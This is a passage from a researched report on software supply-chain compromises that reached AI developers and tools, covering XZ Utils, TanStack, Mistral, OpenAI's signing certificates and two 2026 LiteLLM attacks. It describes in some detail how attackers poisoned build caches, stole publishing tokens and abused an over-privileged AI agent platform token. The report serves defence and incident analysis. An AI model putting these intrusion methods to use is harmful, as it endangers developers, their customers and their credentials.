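The security company Mandiant traced the 3CX attack to another software supplier, Trading Technologies. A 3CX employee had installed X_Trader, the supplier's discontinued program for trading futures, on a personal computer. The employee had downloaded it from the supplier's website and it had a valid signature, but attackers had hidden a backdoor in it. They stole the employee's work login, entered 3CX's network, and reached the servers that built the company's Windows and Mac apps. Mandiant linked the attackers to North Korea and said this was the first time it had seen one software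 supply-chain attack lead to another.

The compromise spread widely in few steps, because one stolen login gave access to an app with customers around the world. The attackers then became selective, much as the SolarWinds attackers had. 3CX said it had more than 600,000 customer companies, but Kaspersky found the attackers' more capable backdoor on fewer than ten machines, some of them at cryptocurrency companies. X_Trader was not part of 3CX's product, so an inventory of the product's dependencies would not have listed it. TeamPCP has since routinely used the same method, compromising a supplier's customer and using that access to publish the next malicious release.

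### Drivers, container images and firmware

AI developers also share suppliers whose software, like Orion, has extensive access to their systems.

An operating system controls graphics chips through a GPU driver. Part of the driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can generally read or change anything in the machine's main memory. Many AI developers use NVIDIA's chips and therefore its drivers. On a machine that serves a model, a malicious driver might be able to copy the model's weights or read customers' requests. It could also corrupt calculations, but doing this undetected and in a way that serves the attacker's purpose would be much harder than stealing data.

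A container image packages a program with the other software it needs. NVIDIA and other vendors publish images in which tools such as PyTorch already work with their chips, and developers use these as base images, adding their own code on top. If a base image were malicious, every image built from it would contain the malicious code. Those images would remain malicious after the vendor withdrew the original, until someone rebuilt them from a clean base. A container normally has fewer privileges than a driver, but it often holds the training code, data and cloud credentials that a thief would want.

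Servers usually contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its operating system remotely. The controller works even while the server's main processor is off, and malware in its firmware, the software stored on the hardware itself, can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. Several server makers buy this firmware from the same supplier, American Megatrends (AMI), so a compromise at AMI could spread to more than one brand of server. Thompson's warning about low-level code is especially relevant here, because most security software runs on the main processor and cannot monitor the controller.

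Operators of large clusters often test new drivers before installing them widely, because a bad one can interrupt an expensive training run. Such testing would help against malware that acts immediately, but a trial of less than two weeks would not have exposed the Orion backdoor. Blocking outgoing internet connections would help more against theft, since it cut off the Orion backdoor on servers that had this restriction. It would do little against destructive malware such as NotPetya, which needed no instructions after its release.

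As of early October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of AI developers receiving a malicious official release of a GPU driver, a chip maker's container image or server firmware. Such a release could still have gone undetected, as the Orion backdoor did for months at organisations with large security budgets.

In the closest confirmed precedent, attackers in 2018 compromised the tool that the Taiwanese manufacturer ASUS used to deliver drivers and firmware to its personal computers, and distributed a signed backdoor through it. Kaspersky estimated that the backdoor may have reached more than a million computers, although the attackers were targeting only about 600 specific machines. Bloomberg reported a server firmware case in 2021, in which intruders allegedly entered Intel's network in 2014 through malware that a server downloaded from the update site of its maker, Supermicro.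 Supermicro rejected the article's allegations. In 2022 a criminal group leaked two of NVIDIA's expired code-signing certificates, and other criminals used them to sign malware, though they did not distribute it through NVIDIA's own downloads.

Accidental flaws in the same products are far better documented. In September 2024 Wiz reported a flaw in the NVIDIA software that gives containers access to graphics chips. A malicious container could use it to take control of the machine it ran on. In June 2025 CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in AMI's management firmware that let them bypass the login. Neither was a supply-chain compromise as ENISA defines the term, and customers fixed both by installing an update from the vendor.

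## Compromised open-source packages: from XZ Utils to self-spreading worms

SolarWinds and 3CX employed staff to protect their products, but an open-source package may have one unpaid maintainer, whose releases thousands of companies install without ever contacting that person. Attackers have taken over such packages in several ways, and since 2025 some of their malware has spread automatically from one package to the next.

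### How attackers take over a package

Some maintainers hand over control voluntarily. In 2018 the owner of event-stream, an npm package with nearly two million downloads a week, had lost interest in it and gave it to a stranger who offered to maintain it. The stranger added a dependency that stole bitcoin from users of one wallet program.

Stealing a publishing credential is much quicker. In September 2025, a fake npm support email tricked the developer Josh Junon into giving away his login details. The attacker used his account to release malicious versions of packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. TeamPCP's March 2026 attack on LiteLLM also involved a compromised maintainer account, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).

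An attacker who can run code inside a project's build pipeline may not need to steal a long-lived credential, because the pipeline itself can publish packages. Many projects have replaced long-lived tokens with trusted publishing. A maintainer tells the registry which code repository and workflow (an automated series of steps) may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity, and the registry issues a credential that expires within minutes. This leaves no permanent token on a laptop to steal, but malicious code inside the approved workflow can still obtain a temporary one.

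Attackers can also exploit package names. They can register look-alikes such as "diango", or use dependency confusion, which targets installers that search both a project's own package index and a public registry. If a project keeps a package only in its own index, an attacker can register the same name publicly, and the installer may fetch the attacker's version.

Attackers can also exploit abandoned repository names. The security company Bloom found that npm's trusted publishing identified repositories only by name, although GitHub also gives each one a permanent number. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, a stranger could create a new one under the old name and publish the package from there. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed npm packages, with over a million combined monthly downloads, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages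 to takeover* (2026). Bloom reported the flaw in June 2026, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw in the meantime.

### XZ Utils: more than two years of preparation

XZ Utils is a set of free tools and a code library for compressing files, and nearly every Linux system includes it. Lasse Collin had maintained it for more than a decade, mostly alone and without pay.

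In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless improvement to the XZ Utils mailing list, and kept contributing useful work. The following spring, two other correspondents, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, began complaining that the project was moving slowly. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until it had a new maintainer. Collin, the maintainer, replied in June 2022 that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the list that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". He added that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work.

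Kumar and Ens left almost no other trace online. Many researchers suspect that whoever controlled the Jia Tan account invented them, though nobody has proved it. At the time, their messages looked like the ordinary impatience that volunteer maintainers often face.

Jia Tan gained permission to change XZ's code directly and was publishing its releases by March 2023. That month, Jia Tan also became the project's main contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by feeding programs malformed data. In July, Jia Tan got OSS-Fuzz to test XZ without a feature that the backdoor would later use.

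The backdoor appeared in version 5.6.0, released in February 2024. Its makers exploited the difference between a project's public repository, where developers work on the code, and the source code archive it publishes for each release. The two rarely match exactly, because archives like XZ's normally contain extra build scripts that the developers' tools generate. Linux distributions, which assemble Linux systems from thousands of packages, commonly built XZ from the archive.

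Jia Tan put most of the malicious code in the repository, hidden in two files that looked like test data for the compression library. People can't read such files, and some are deliberately corrupted to test how the program handles damaged data. The altered build script that extracted the code and added it to the library was only in the release archive, so anyone who compiled XZ from the repository got a clean program.

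The script also limited the backdoor to builds of Debian or Red Hat style packages for the most common type of server processor, so a developer who compiled the malicious archive for personal use would usually have found nothing wrong.

The real target was OpenSSH, the program through which administrators log in to most Linux servers. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ itself, but several distributions had modified it to report its status to systemd, the software that starts and supervises other programs, using a library that also loaded XZ's library. As a result, code from a compression tool maintained by one volunteer ran inside the program that controlled remote logins. The backdoor let only someone with a particular secret key run commands on the server without a valid login.

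Jia Tan then urged distributions to adopt the new version. A Fedora developer later recalled weeks of friendly messages recommending its "great new features". A follow-up release in March removed errors that the backdoor caused in a memory-checking tool.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor by accident. He was running speed tests on a development version of Debian and wanted as little background activity as possible. He noticed that failed logins were using a surprising amount of processor time, and that a login took 0.8 seconds instead of about 0.3. He also remembered seeing odd memory errors some weeks earlier. He traced the delay to XZ's library, warned the distributions privately, and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first malicious release.

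By then the backdoor had reached test and fast-moving editions of several distributions, including Debian, Fedora and openSUSE, but not the stable editions that most companies run on their servers. New stable editions of Fedora and Ubuntu were due the following month. Nobody has reported an attack that used the backdoor.

Few attackers would spend more than two years on one package, so this method is probably rare. But the XZ case is no basis for estimating how rare. The backdoor was discovered only because one engineer, while testing something else, investigated a half-second delay that a better-written backdoor would not have caused.

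### Two early attacks on AI packages

In December 2022 an attacker used dependency confusion against the training framework PyTorch. PyTorch's daily test builds required a package called torchtriton, which the project kept in its own index. The attacker registered the same name on PyPI, and pip chose that copy. Anyone who installed the Linux test build through pip between 25 and 30 December could have received it. When imported, the malicious package collected login keys and other files from the user's home directory and sent them off the machine. It had more than 2,300 downloads. PyTorch renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI. The attack did not affect the stable release.

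Two years later an attacker compromised the build pipeline of Ultralytics, whose popular library detects objects in images. The attacker proposed a change that made the pipeline run outside commands and corrupted its cache, which stores files to speed up later runs. The pipeline then published a version of the library that secretly mined cryptocurrency. The maintainers' replacement contained the same malware because the pipeline was still compromised. A few days later the attacker published two more malicious versions using an old PyPI token that the project had not revoked, even though it had switched to trusted publishing.

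Neither attack led to any known theft of a model. The Ultralytics attacker could have stolen credentials from thousands of AI developers' machines but instead used the machines to mine small amounts of cryptocurrency.

### Axios and OpenAI's signing certificate

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the internet. On 31 March 2026, hackers used a hijacked developer's account to publish two malicious versions of it. They were available for about three hours and installed a program that gave the attackers remote control of the machine, CPO Magazine reports. Google has linked the campaign to a North Korean group, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), an article from the unrelated news outlet Axios.

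During those three hours, an automated workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of them. The workflow prepared OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, for release. It therefore had access to the certificate that identifies an app as OpenAI's own, and to the material needed for notarization, in which Apple scans an app and approves it for distribution.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes the incident to a misconfigured workflow. The workflow referenced a GitHub Action by a floating tag, which the action's publisher can move to different code at any time, instead of pinning it to a specific commit. It also set no minimum age for new packages, so it accepted a release that was at most a few hours old.

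OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not copied the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway, because a fake OpenAI app signed with it could have reached people who never used the Axios library.

Replacing the certificate took time because revoking the old one immediately could have stopped Macs from opening newly downloaded copies of genuine apps. OpenAI first arranged for Apple to refuse new notarizations under the old certificate, so Macs would by default block any new app signed with it, though users could override the block. OpenAI then gave users until 8 May to update. It also checked past notarizations and found no unexpected ones.

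### How a package worm spreads

The malicious versions of Axios could steal secrets from machines that installed them, but a person had to decide what to do next. Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm in September 2025, automated that decision. It posted stolen secrets in public GitHub repositories that it named "Shai-Hulud".

When a developer or a build pipeline installed an infected package, the package's installation script ran the worm. The worm used TruffleHog, a legitimate tool for finding accidentally exposed secrets, to search the machine for credentials. If it found a valid npm token, it looked up which packages that token could publish. It then downloaded those packages, added itself to each, raised the version number and published the result. Developers who installed the new versions started the process again.

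With one stolen token that controlled twenty packages, the worm could publish twenty malicious releases in a few minutes. A human attacker with hundreds of stolen tokens might use only the most valuable, but the worm used every one it could. This also made it easy to detect. It published malicious versions of obscure packages, posted victims' secrets publicly, and made some private repositories public. Security companies and GitHub noticed quickly.

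GitHub later said it had removed more than 500 infected packages, far more than first reported. A second version spread in November 2025. It ran before the rest of the package had installed, and could delete the user's files if it found no usable credentials.

GitHub responded with a plan to make npm publishing harder to hijack through stronger login checks, shorter-lived tokens and wider use of trusted publishing. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the GitHub recommendations for npm maintainers* (2026) explains the plan to maintainers. These changes address the first worm's method, which depended on finding tokens that were still valid. Eight months later, a related worm got into a project that already used trusted publishing.

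### TanStack: a pipeline that published malware

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. One of them, react-router, has more than three million downloads a week, according to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026). On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages without stealing a maintainer's password or npm token.

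The attack depended on a cache that two of TanStack's workflows shared. One workflow built proposed changes, which any outsider could submit, to measure their effect on package size. The other published official releases. The developer who wrote the size check had tried to make it safe by giving it read-only access to the repository. But TanStack's *Postmortem* explains that GitHub's permission setting did not cover the cache, so an outsider's code could leave files there for the release workflow to use.

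On the morning of the attack, the attacker submitted a proposal described as a simplification of the build. The size check ran the proposed code automatically, without a maintainer's approval, and the code saved malicious files in the cache. Two minutes later, the attacker edited the proposal so that it no longer changed anything, then closed it. A maintainer who looked at it afterwards would have seen an empty proposal, but the malicious files were still in the cache.

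Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted another contributor's unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the cache and ran the malicious files, which took the workflow's temporary identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The project's tests failed, so the pipeline skipped its own publishing step, but the malware did not need that step. A second accepted fix started another run, and the malware published a second version of every package six minutes after the first batch.

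The malicious releases carried valid provenance because they came from TanStack's release workflow. None of the weaknesses was new. A researcher had described this kind of cache attack in 2024, and the Ultralytics attacker had used a similar one later that year. TanStack found that the code for taking the token from memory was copied directly from a 2025 attack on a popular GitHub Action. TanStack had not checked its workflows for a setting that security researchers had long warned about.

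TanStack had no alerts for its own releases and learned of the attack from an external researcher. It says the delay was about 20 minutes, but its timeline shows the report arriving at around 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first malicious release. TanStack also admits it was lucky that the attacker's code broke the project's tests, and thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

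Removing the packages took longer than finding them. npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version if other packages depend on it, and this applied to nearly all the affected packages. TanStack could only mark them as unsafe and wait for npm's security team, so people could still install them for hours longer. react-router alone has three million downloads a week, or about 18,000 an hour, across all its versions. TanStack did not know how many people had downloaded the malicious versions.

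The malware then spread like a worm. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), TanStack's advisory in a public vulnerability database, describes how it stole cloud, GitHub and npm credentials, looked up other packages the victim maintained, and republished them with the same malware. JFrog found the same behaviour and says it shows how a compromised build environment can spread an infection from one programming ecosystem to another.

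The wave hit more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, according to SafeDep. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) links it to TeamPCP and reports that the malware also looked for credentials belonging to AI tools. On some machines, the malware changed the settings of Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code and the editor Visual Studio Code so that it ran again whenever the developer opened either program, even if they had deleted the infected package.

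### What reached Mistral and OpenAI

Mistral publishes libraries that let programs use its models. According to Mistral (2026), the worm reached one of its developers' devices, and malicious versions of its npm libraries appeared between about two and a half and four hours after the first TanStack release. A malicious version of its Python library followed on PyPI soon after midnight UTC. Each was available for about three hours.

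The Hacker News described the npm versions as running the same malware as TanStack's, but Mistral later found that they did not work because they referred to a missing file. The Python version, mistralai 2.4.6, did work. When imported on a Linux machine, it downloaded a second program that ran in the background and collected credentials. The victims would mostly have been developers building products on Mistral's models.

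The malicious Python release bypassed Mistral's normal pipeline. Mistral used trusted publishing for its official releases, but according to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), the repository contained no source code or workflow run for version 2.4.6. The worm most likely found another credential that could still publish the package, as the Ultralytics attacker had. Mistral says the attack did not affect its wider infrastructure, and closed its investigation on 14 May.

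The malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices, then gained access to some of the internal source code repositories those employees could use. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers took "only limited credential material" from these repositories, and no other information or code. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had reached customer data or production systems, altered its software, or used the stolen credentials to gain further access.

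This is OpenAI's own account, published two days after the attack, though it hired an outside firm to help investigate. Finding "no evidence" of further access also doesn't prove there was none. Still, the company disclosed some unflattering details, including that the affected repositories contained signing certificates for its Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android apps. OpenAI had announced a new Mac certificate after the Axios attack a month earlier and now had to replace it again, giving Mac users until 12 June to update.

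After the Axios compromise, OpenAI had also begun configuring its machines to reject very new packages and to check where packages came from. It was introducing these settings in phases, and the two devices had not yet received them. The settings would have stopped both devices from downloading the malicious package.

Neither company reported any theft of model weights. For OpenAI, that may owe something to the limited set of repositories that the malware reached.

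Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, was another victim and received a ransom demand. Mandiant examined the company's records and found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

### Tensorlake: detected in 11 minutes

Tensorlake runs a cloud service where developers can run AI agents, and the code those agents write, in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access. On 8 October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the npm package that developers use to connect to the service. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) links the release to ChainDrop, an earlier campaign that used stolen publishing credentials. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) also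 identifies the malware as a form of Shai-Hulud.

The sandbox gave no protection because the malware ran as soon as a developer installed the package on a laptop or in a build pipeline. It looked for npm and GitHub tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings of AI development tools, and tried to republish any packages the victim controlled.

Researchers detected it about 11 minutes after publication, according to *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week across all versions, or about 13 every 11 minutes. The number of malicious downloads could have been higher, since npm took longer to remove the release, but it was probably tiny compared with the tens of thousands in each LiteLLM attack. Even so, a single infected pipeline with the right credentials could have started another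 wave.

The malware also monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen and, under some conditions, could erase the user's home directory if the owner revoked one. A victim who followed the usual advice to revoke stolen credentials immediately could therefore have lost those files if the infected machine was still online.

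## The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

LiteLLM is much better known than Tensorlake's package. Developers and their build pipelines install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026. In March they uploaded the files with a stolen token, and in October they made LiteLLM's release pipeline build and publish the malware.

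### Why an AI gateway holds so many keys

LiteLLM, an open-source product from BerriAI, gives programs one interface to more than 100 model providers. Many providers expect requests in their own format, so LiteLLM accepts requests in a single format and translates them for whichever provider the developer has chosen, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Developers can use LiteLLM as a library inside a single program or run it as a gateway, a server through which a company sends its requests. An administrator gives the gateway the company's real provider keys and issues each team a virtual key that works only at the gateway. When a request arrives, the gateway checks the virtual key, adds the real one, forwards the request and records the cost. The company can cap one team's spending or cancel its access without changing the real keys, and far fewer programs need a copy of those keys.

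The disadvantage is that an intruder who takes over the gateway can reach the administrator's master key, the database login, and the key for every provider the company uses, according to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026). Provider keys in the settings file are in plain text, and those in the database can be decrypted with a key kept on the same server. Penligent, a security company, adds that a gateway may log prompts and answers, and pass on calls from AI agents to outside tools.

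On 18 March 2026, six days before the first compromise, LiteLLM (2026) reported a bug that could copy users' credentials in plain text into the gateway's spending records and customers' monitoring systems.

### March: a security scanner with access to the publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner. On 19 March, TeamPCP used one of the project's service accounts to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also pointed 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action at malicious code. SOCRadar (2026) traces the whole chain to someone replacing a credential without fully revoking the old one, and LiteLLM made a similar mistake two months later.

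LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe three weaknesses in that pipeline. It did not pin Trivy, so it installed whichever version was current. It ran every step in one shared environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and container image registries. By their account, a malicious copy of Trivy ran during the scan, read the credentials, which the scan did not need, and sent them to the attackers. Pinning Trivy, running it in a separate environment or replacing the long-lived PyPI credentials with trusted publishing could each have prevented the theft.

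Exactly how the token leaked remains unproven. BoostSecurity Labs checked logs from LiteLLM's pipeline, and every run it sampled had installed Trivy 0.69.3, the last clean version. The malicious version may have run at another time, or the token may have leaked by another route. A link to the Trivy compromise is still likely, because PyPI also blames Trivy for the leak and the same group carried out both attacks.

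At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed at about 10:52, according to Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository. In 1.82.7, the malware ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway code. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth startup file, so the malware ran whenever Python started.

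The malware collected login keys for remote servers, cloud credentials, Kubernetes secrets, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malware also tried to spread to every machine in a Kubernetes cluster and could install a backdoor that fetched further programs.

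The startup file also caused the crashes that exposed the attack, because each Python process it launched read the same file and launched another. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch noticed when his code editor, Cursor, crashed, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). He had LiteLLM installed only because a Cursor plug-in depended on it, as HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* explains.

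McMahon investigated with help from Anthropic's model Claude. In a transcript quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Claude examined a fresh download in an isolated container, confirmed that the malicious version was still on PyPI, and suggested the address for reporting it. Version 1.82.7 had no startup file, so it would not have caused the same runaway processes. If the attackers had stopped at that version, the malware would have run on fewer machines but might have lasted much longer.

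The attack did not affect people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, because LiteLLM had pinned the image's dependencies. It also did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service or people who installed LiteLLM from the source code on GitHub.

### How long the malicious versions were available in March

Published figures for the March exposure window range from 40 minutes to more than five hours. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, but it also tells anyone who installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems. The team and PyPI had finished deleting the packages by 16:00. Nobody could install them after the quarantine, so the five-hour window is a cautious range for checking systems but overstates the exposure.

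PyPI, which imposed the quarantine, says the packages were exposed for 2 hours and 32 minutes. Counted from the first upload, that puts the start of the quarantine at about 13:11 UTC. PyPI also says it received its first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, at about 11:58. If the 40-minute figure were right, PyPI would have quarantined the packages before anyone had reported them. HackerNoon's time of about 11:25 is also earlier than the first report.

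PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, over a longer window than the 46 minutes in which FutureSearch counted 46,996. The longer window barely changes the estimated share of installs that took the newest version, because the expected number of downloads grows with it. PyPI estimates that share at 40 to 50 per cent, and FutureSearch's figures imply about 46 per cent.

### How many organisations lost secrets

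In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of files that the malware stole in the March attack, and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports this finding and CloudSEK's count of nearly 2,500 exposed organisations.

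CloudSEK's figure is a reconstruction of exposure, not a count of confirmed thefts. The title of eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) presents the exposure as fact, but the text says only that the releases "may have exposed" credentials.

Hudson Rock's method also has limits, because one company can own several domains, and a domain name in a stolen file may belong to a customer or supplier of the company whose machine was infected. The two counts are close, but that is weak confirmation if both companies used the same stolen data. Both counts could be too low, because the archive may not contain everything the attackers took.

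Sources differ on what CloudSEK's other figure, about 434,000, counts. eSecurity Planet refers to hundreds of thousands of build pipelines, while SOCRadar says it counts pipeline files. One pipeline can leave many files, so if SOCRadar is right, the number of pipelines could be far smaller.

The figure of around 2,500 organisations is at least plausible given 119,000 downloads. That is about 48 downloads per organisation, which repeated downloads by build pipelines could explain. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, was one victim that came forward.

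### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM stopped publishing releases while Google's Mandiant helped it investigate. According to Dholakia and Jaff, the team deleted or replaced the affected credentials and others near them, and removed about 6,000 open branches (parallel copies of the code) that attackers might have misused. It also compared earlier releases with the source code on GitHub to check that nobody had altered them.

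On 30 March LiteLLM released version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline. Its plan split the work among four isolated environments, for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, so a malicious scanner would have no access to publishing credentials. Trusted publishing replaced the permanent PyPI token. LiteLLM also began to sign its container images so that customers could recognise one uploaded with a stolen registry password.

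By October, LiteLLM's releases went through a private repository, and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish them, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, an article in the German trade press. LiteLLM had also hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit the gateway, and was paying outside researchers who reported flaws. Supply-chain problems were in the highest category of that reward scheme (LiteLLM, 2026).

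### October: from a leaked key to a malicious release

LiteLLM used a system separate from this pipeline, the LiteLLM Agent Platform, to run AI agents that worked on its code. On 27 May someone committed a configuration file containing the platform's master key to a public GitHub repository. The team noticed quickly and overwrote the commit, but this could not remove any copies that other people had already made. The team also listed the exposed keys for revocation but never revoked the master key.

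The table follows LiteLLM's root-cause report of 23 October, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes the master key |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to enter the Agent Platform and takes a GitHub token |
| 10 October, 22:11–22:12 | The attacker uses that token to steal two engineers' tokens |
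| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and changes the release pipeline |
| 21 October, 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 to PyPI |
| 21 October, 11:46 | The pipeline publishes malicious container images |
| 21 October, 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes the pipeline's run records |
| 21 October, 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
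| 21 October, 13:23 | PyPI quarantines version 1.107.0 |
| 21 October, 14:20 | The last malicious Docker Hub tags are gone or point to clean images |

The Agent Platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. Proposing changes requires few permissions, but the token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and LiteLLM had not restricted it, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. The attacker created temporary branches in two internal repositories and used them to run workflows that captured the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. Minutes later the attacker deleted the records of those runs.

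The attacker waited eleven days, then on 21 October used the owner's token to switch off the rules that protect important branches and alter the release workflow. The altered workflow took its source code from a repository called "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real one, "BerriAI/litellm", which has no hyphen.

The release still needed approval. Under LiteLLM's normal rule, an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account locked to a device in the office approves it. Earlier that week the team had relaxed the rule to let any engineer approve a release that another had started, because it wanted to publish more often and add bug fixes to older versions. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

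Requiring two engineers protects against a careless or dishonest employee, and against a thief who has stolen one account. It protects much less if both accounts can be stolen in the same way. The attacker had used the same owner-level access to take both tokens within about a minute, and the rule didn't check that two different people were using the accounts.

The old rule would have made the attack harder, though perhaps not impossible. The attacker would have needed the office device or a way around the rule, such as changing the organisation's settings, which an owner can usually do. The attacker may have been waiting for LiteLLM to relax the rule, since someone with access to every repository might have noticed the change, but the timing could equally have been luck.

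On the day of the attack, LiteLLM gave a different explanation. It suspected that the intruder had entered an internal gateway through a recently patched flaw and found the GitHub tokens in the gateway's logs, where the coding assistant Claude Code had sometimes placed them. Help Net Security and IT-Administrator reported this version. LiteLLM later said parts of its early account were inaccurate or incomplete, and that the root-cause report replaced it.

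### Official files with malware inside

In March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release pipeline, so a customer who compared PyPI with GitHub would have found two versions on PyPI that LiteLLM had never released on GitHub. According to LiteLLM, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware in October. IT-Administrator reported that the source code GitHub listed for version 1.107.0 was clean. SolarWinds' customers had faced the same combination of clean source code and a signed, malicious release in 2020.

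The October release contained one visible clue in its container image's build records, which named the look-alike repository as the source, according to a Socket analysis cited by Help Net Security. A customer who checked only that LiteLLM had signed the image would have accepted it. Software that compared the recorded source with the correct repository name could have rejected the image because of the extra hyphen.

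Docker users, who had been protected in March, were exposed this time. The malicious images carried the tag for version 1.107.0 and the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", which LiteLLM moves to newer images over time. Someone who had chosen "main-stable" as the cautious option could receive the malware by restarting a server, if the server fetched a new image when it restarted. The malware was available on Docker Hub for more than two and a half hours, about 50 minutes longer than on PyPI. Customers of LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected.

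The October malware also targeted AI tools much more heavily. It searched for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and tried to extract credentials and model settings from the databases of LiteLLM gateways. It ran on Windows, macOS and Linux, took browser logins and cookies, and again started whenever Python did. Every hour it checked for further code to run, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). Even using pip to look for the infected version would have started the malware, so LiteLLM advised people to delete the malicious files before running Python.

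Outsiders noticed the October attack faster. TecnoAndroid reports that several security companies spotted the release within six minutes, and Machluf reported it after about 26. In March, PyPI received its first report after 79 minutes. PyPI's removal was no faster in October, taking 77 minutes from Machluf's report, compared with 72 minutes from the first report in March. These periods may not be exactly comparable, because someone else may have reported the October release to PyPI before Machluf did. If they are, faster detection accounts for the whole reduction in the exposure window, from about two and a half hours to an hour and 43 minutes.

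### Why the March reforms failed, and what LiteLLM changed next

The root-cause report attributes the October attack to the unrevoked master key, the owner's unrestricted token and the relaxed approval rule. These weaknesses differed from those of March. The new pipeline gave scanners no publishing credentials, and it could publish without a PyPI token, so the attacker did not need to steal one.

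The owner's token gave access to the engineers' tokens, the branch protection settings and the release workflow, so much of the defence depended on a credential outside the hardened pipeline. This made the controls less independent than LiteLLM suggested when it initially said the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The reforms had made it harder for a malicious dependency to reach the release process, but they did far less against someone who already had an owner's powers.

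After the attack, LiteLLM began to revoke or replace every authentication token across the organisation. On 23 October it replaced the key that signs its container images, and in November it stopped storing a signing key. It now uses keyless signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity and receives a short-lived certificate for each release. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but it would not have stopped the October attacker, who used the real pipeline to do the signing.

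LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule under pressure to release quickly, so a slower schedule might help more. On 2 November LiteLLM (2026) announced changes to how often it publishes and a trial of long-term support versions, which receive fixes without frequent new features. If customers can stay on one version for longer, the team should have less reason to rush fixes into several old ones. On 23 November it said that the security consultancy Trail of Bits had helped it harden the software and that fixes were coming.

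LiteLLM also opened a private registry on 12 November to give organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before making those fixes public. It did so because attackers with AI agents can quickly work out from a public fix how to exploit the original flaw. Attackers had already exploited one LiteLLM flaw within about 36 hours. The registry does not address the problem behind the October attack, and it gives LiteLLM another release channel to protect.

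## Compromised service providers and data vendors

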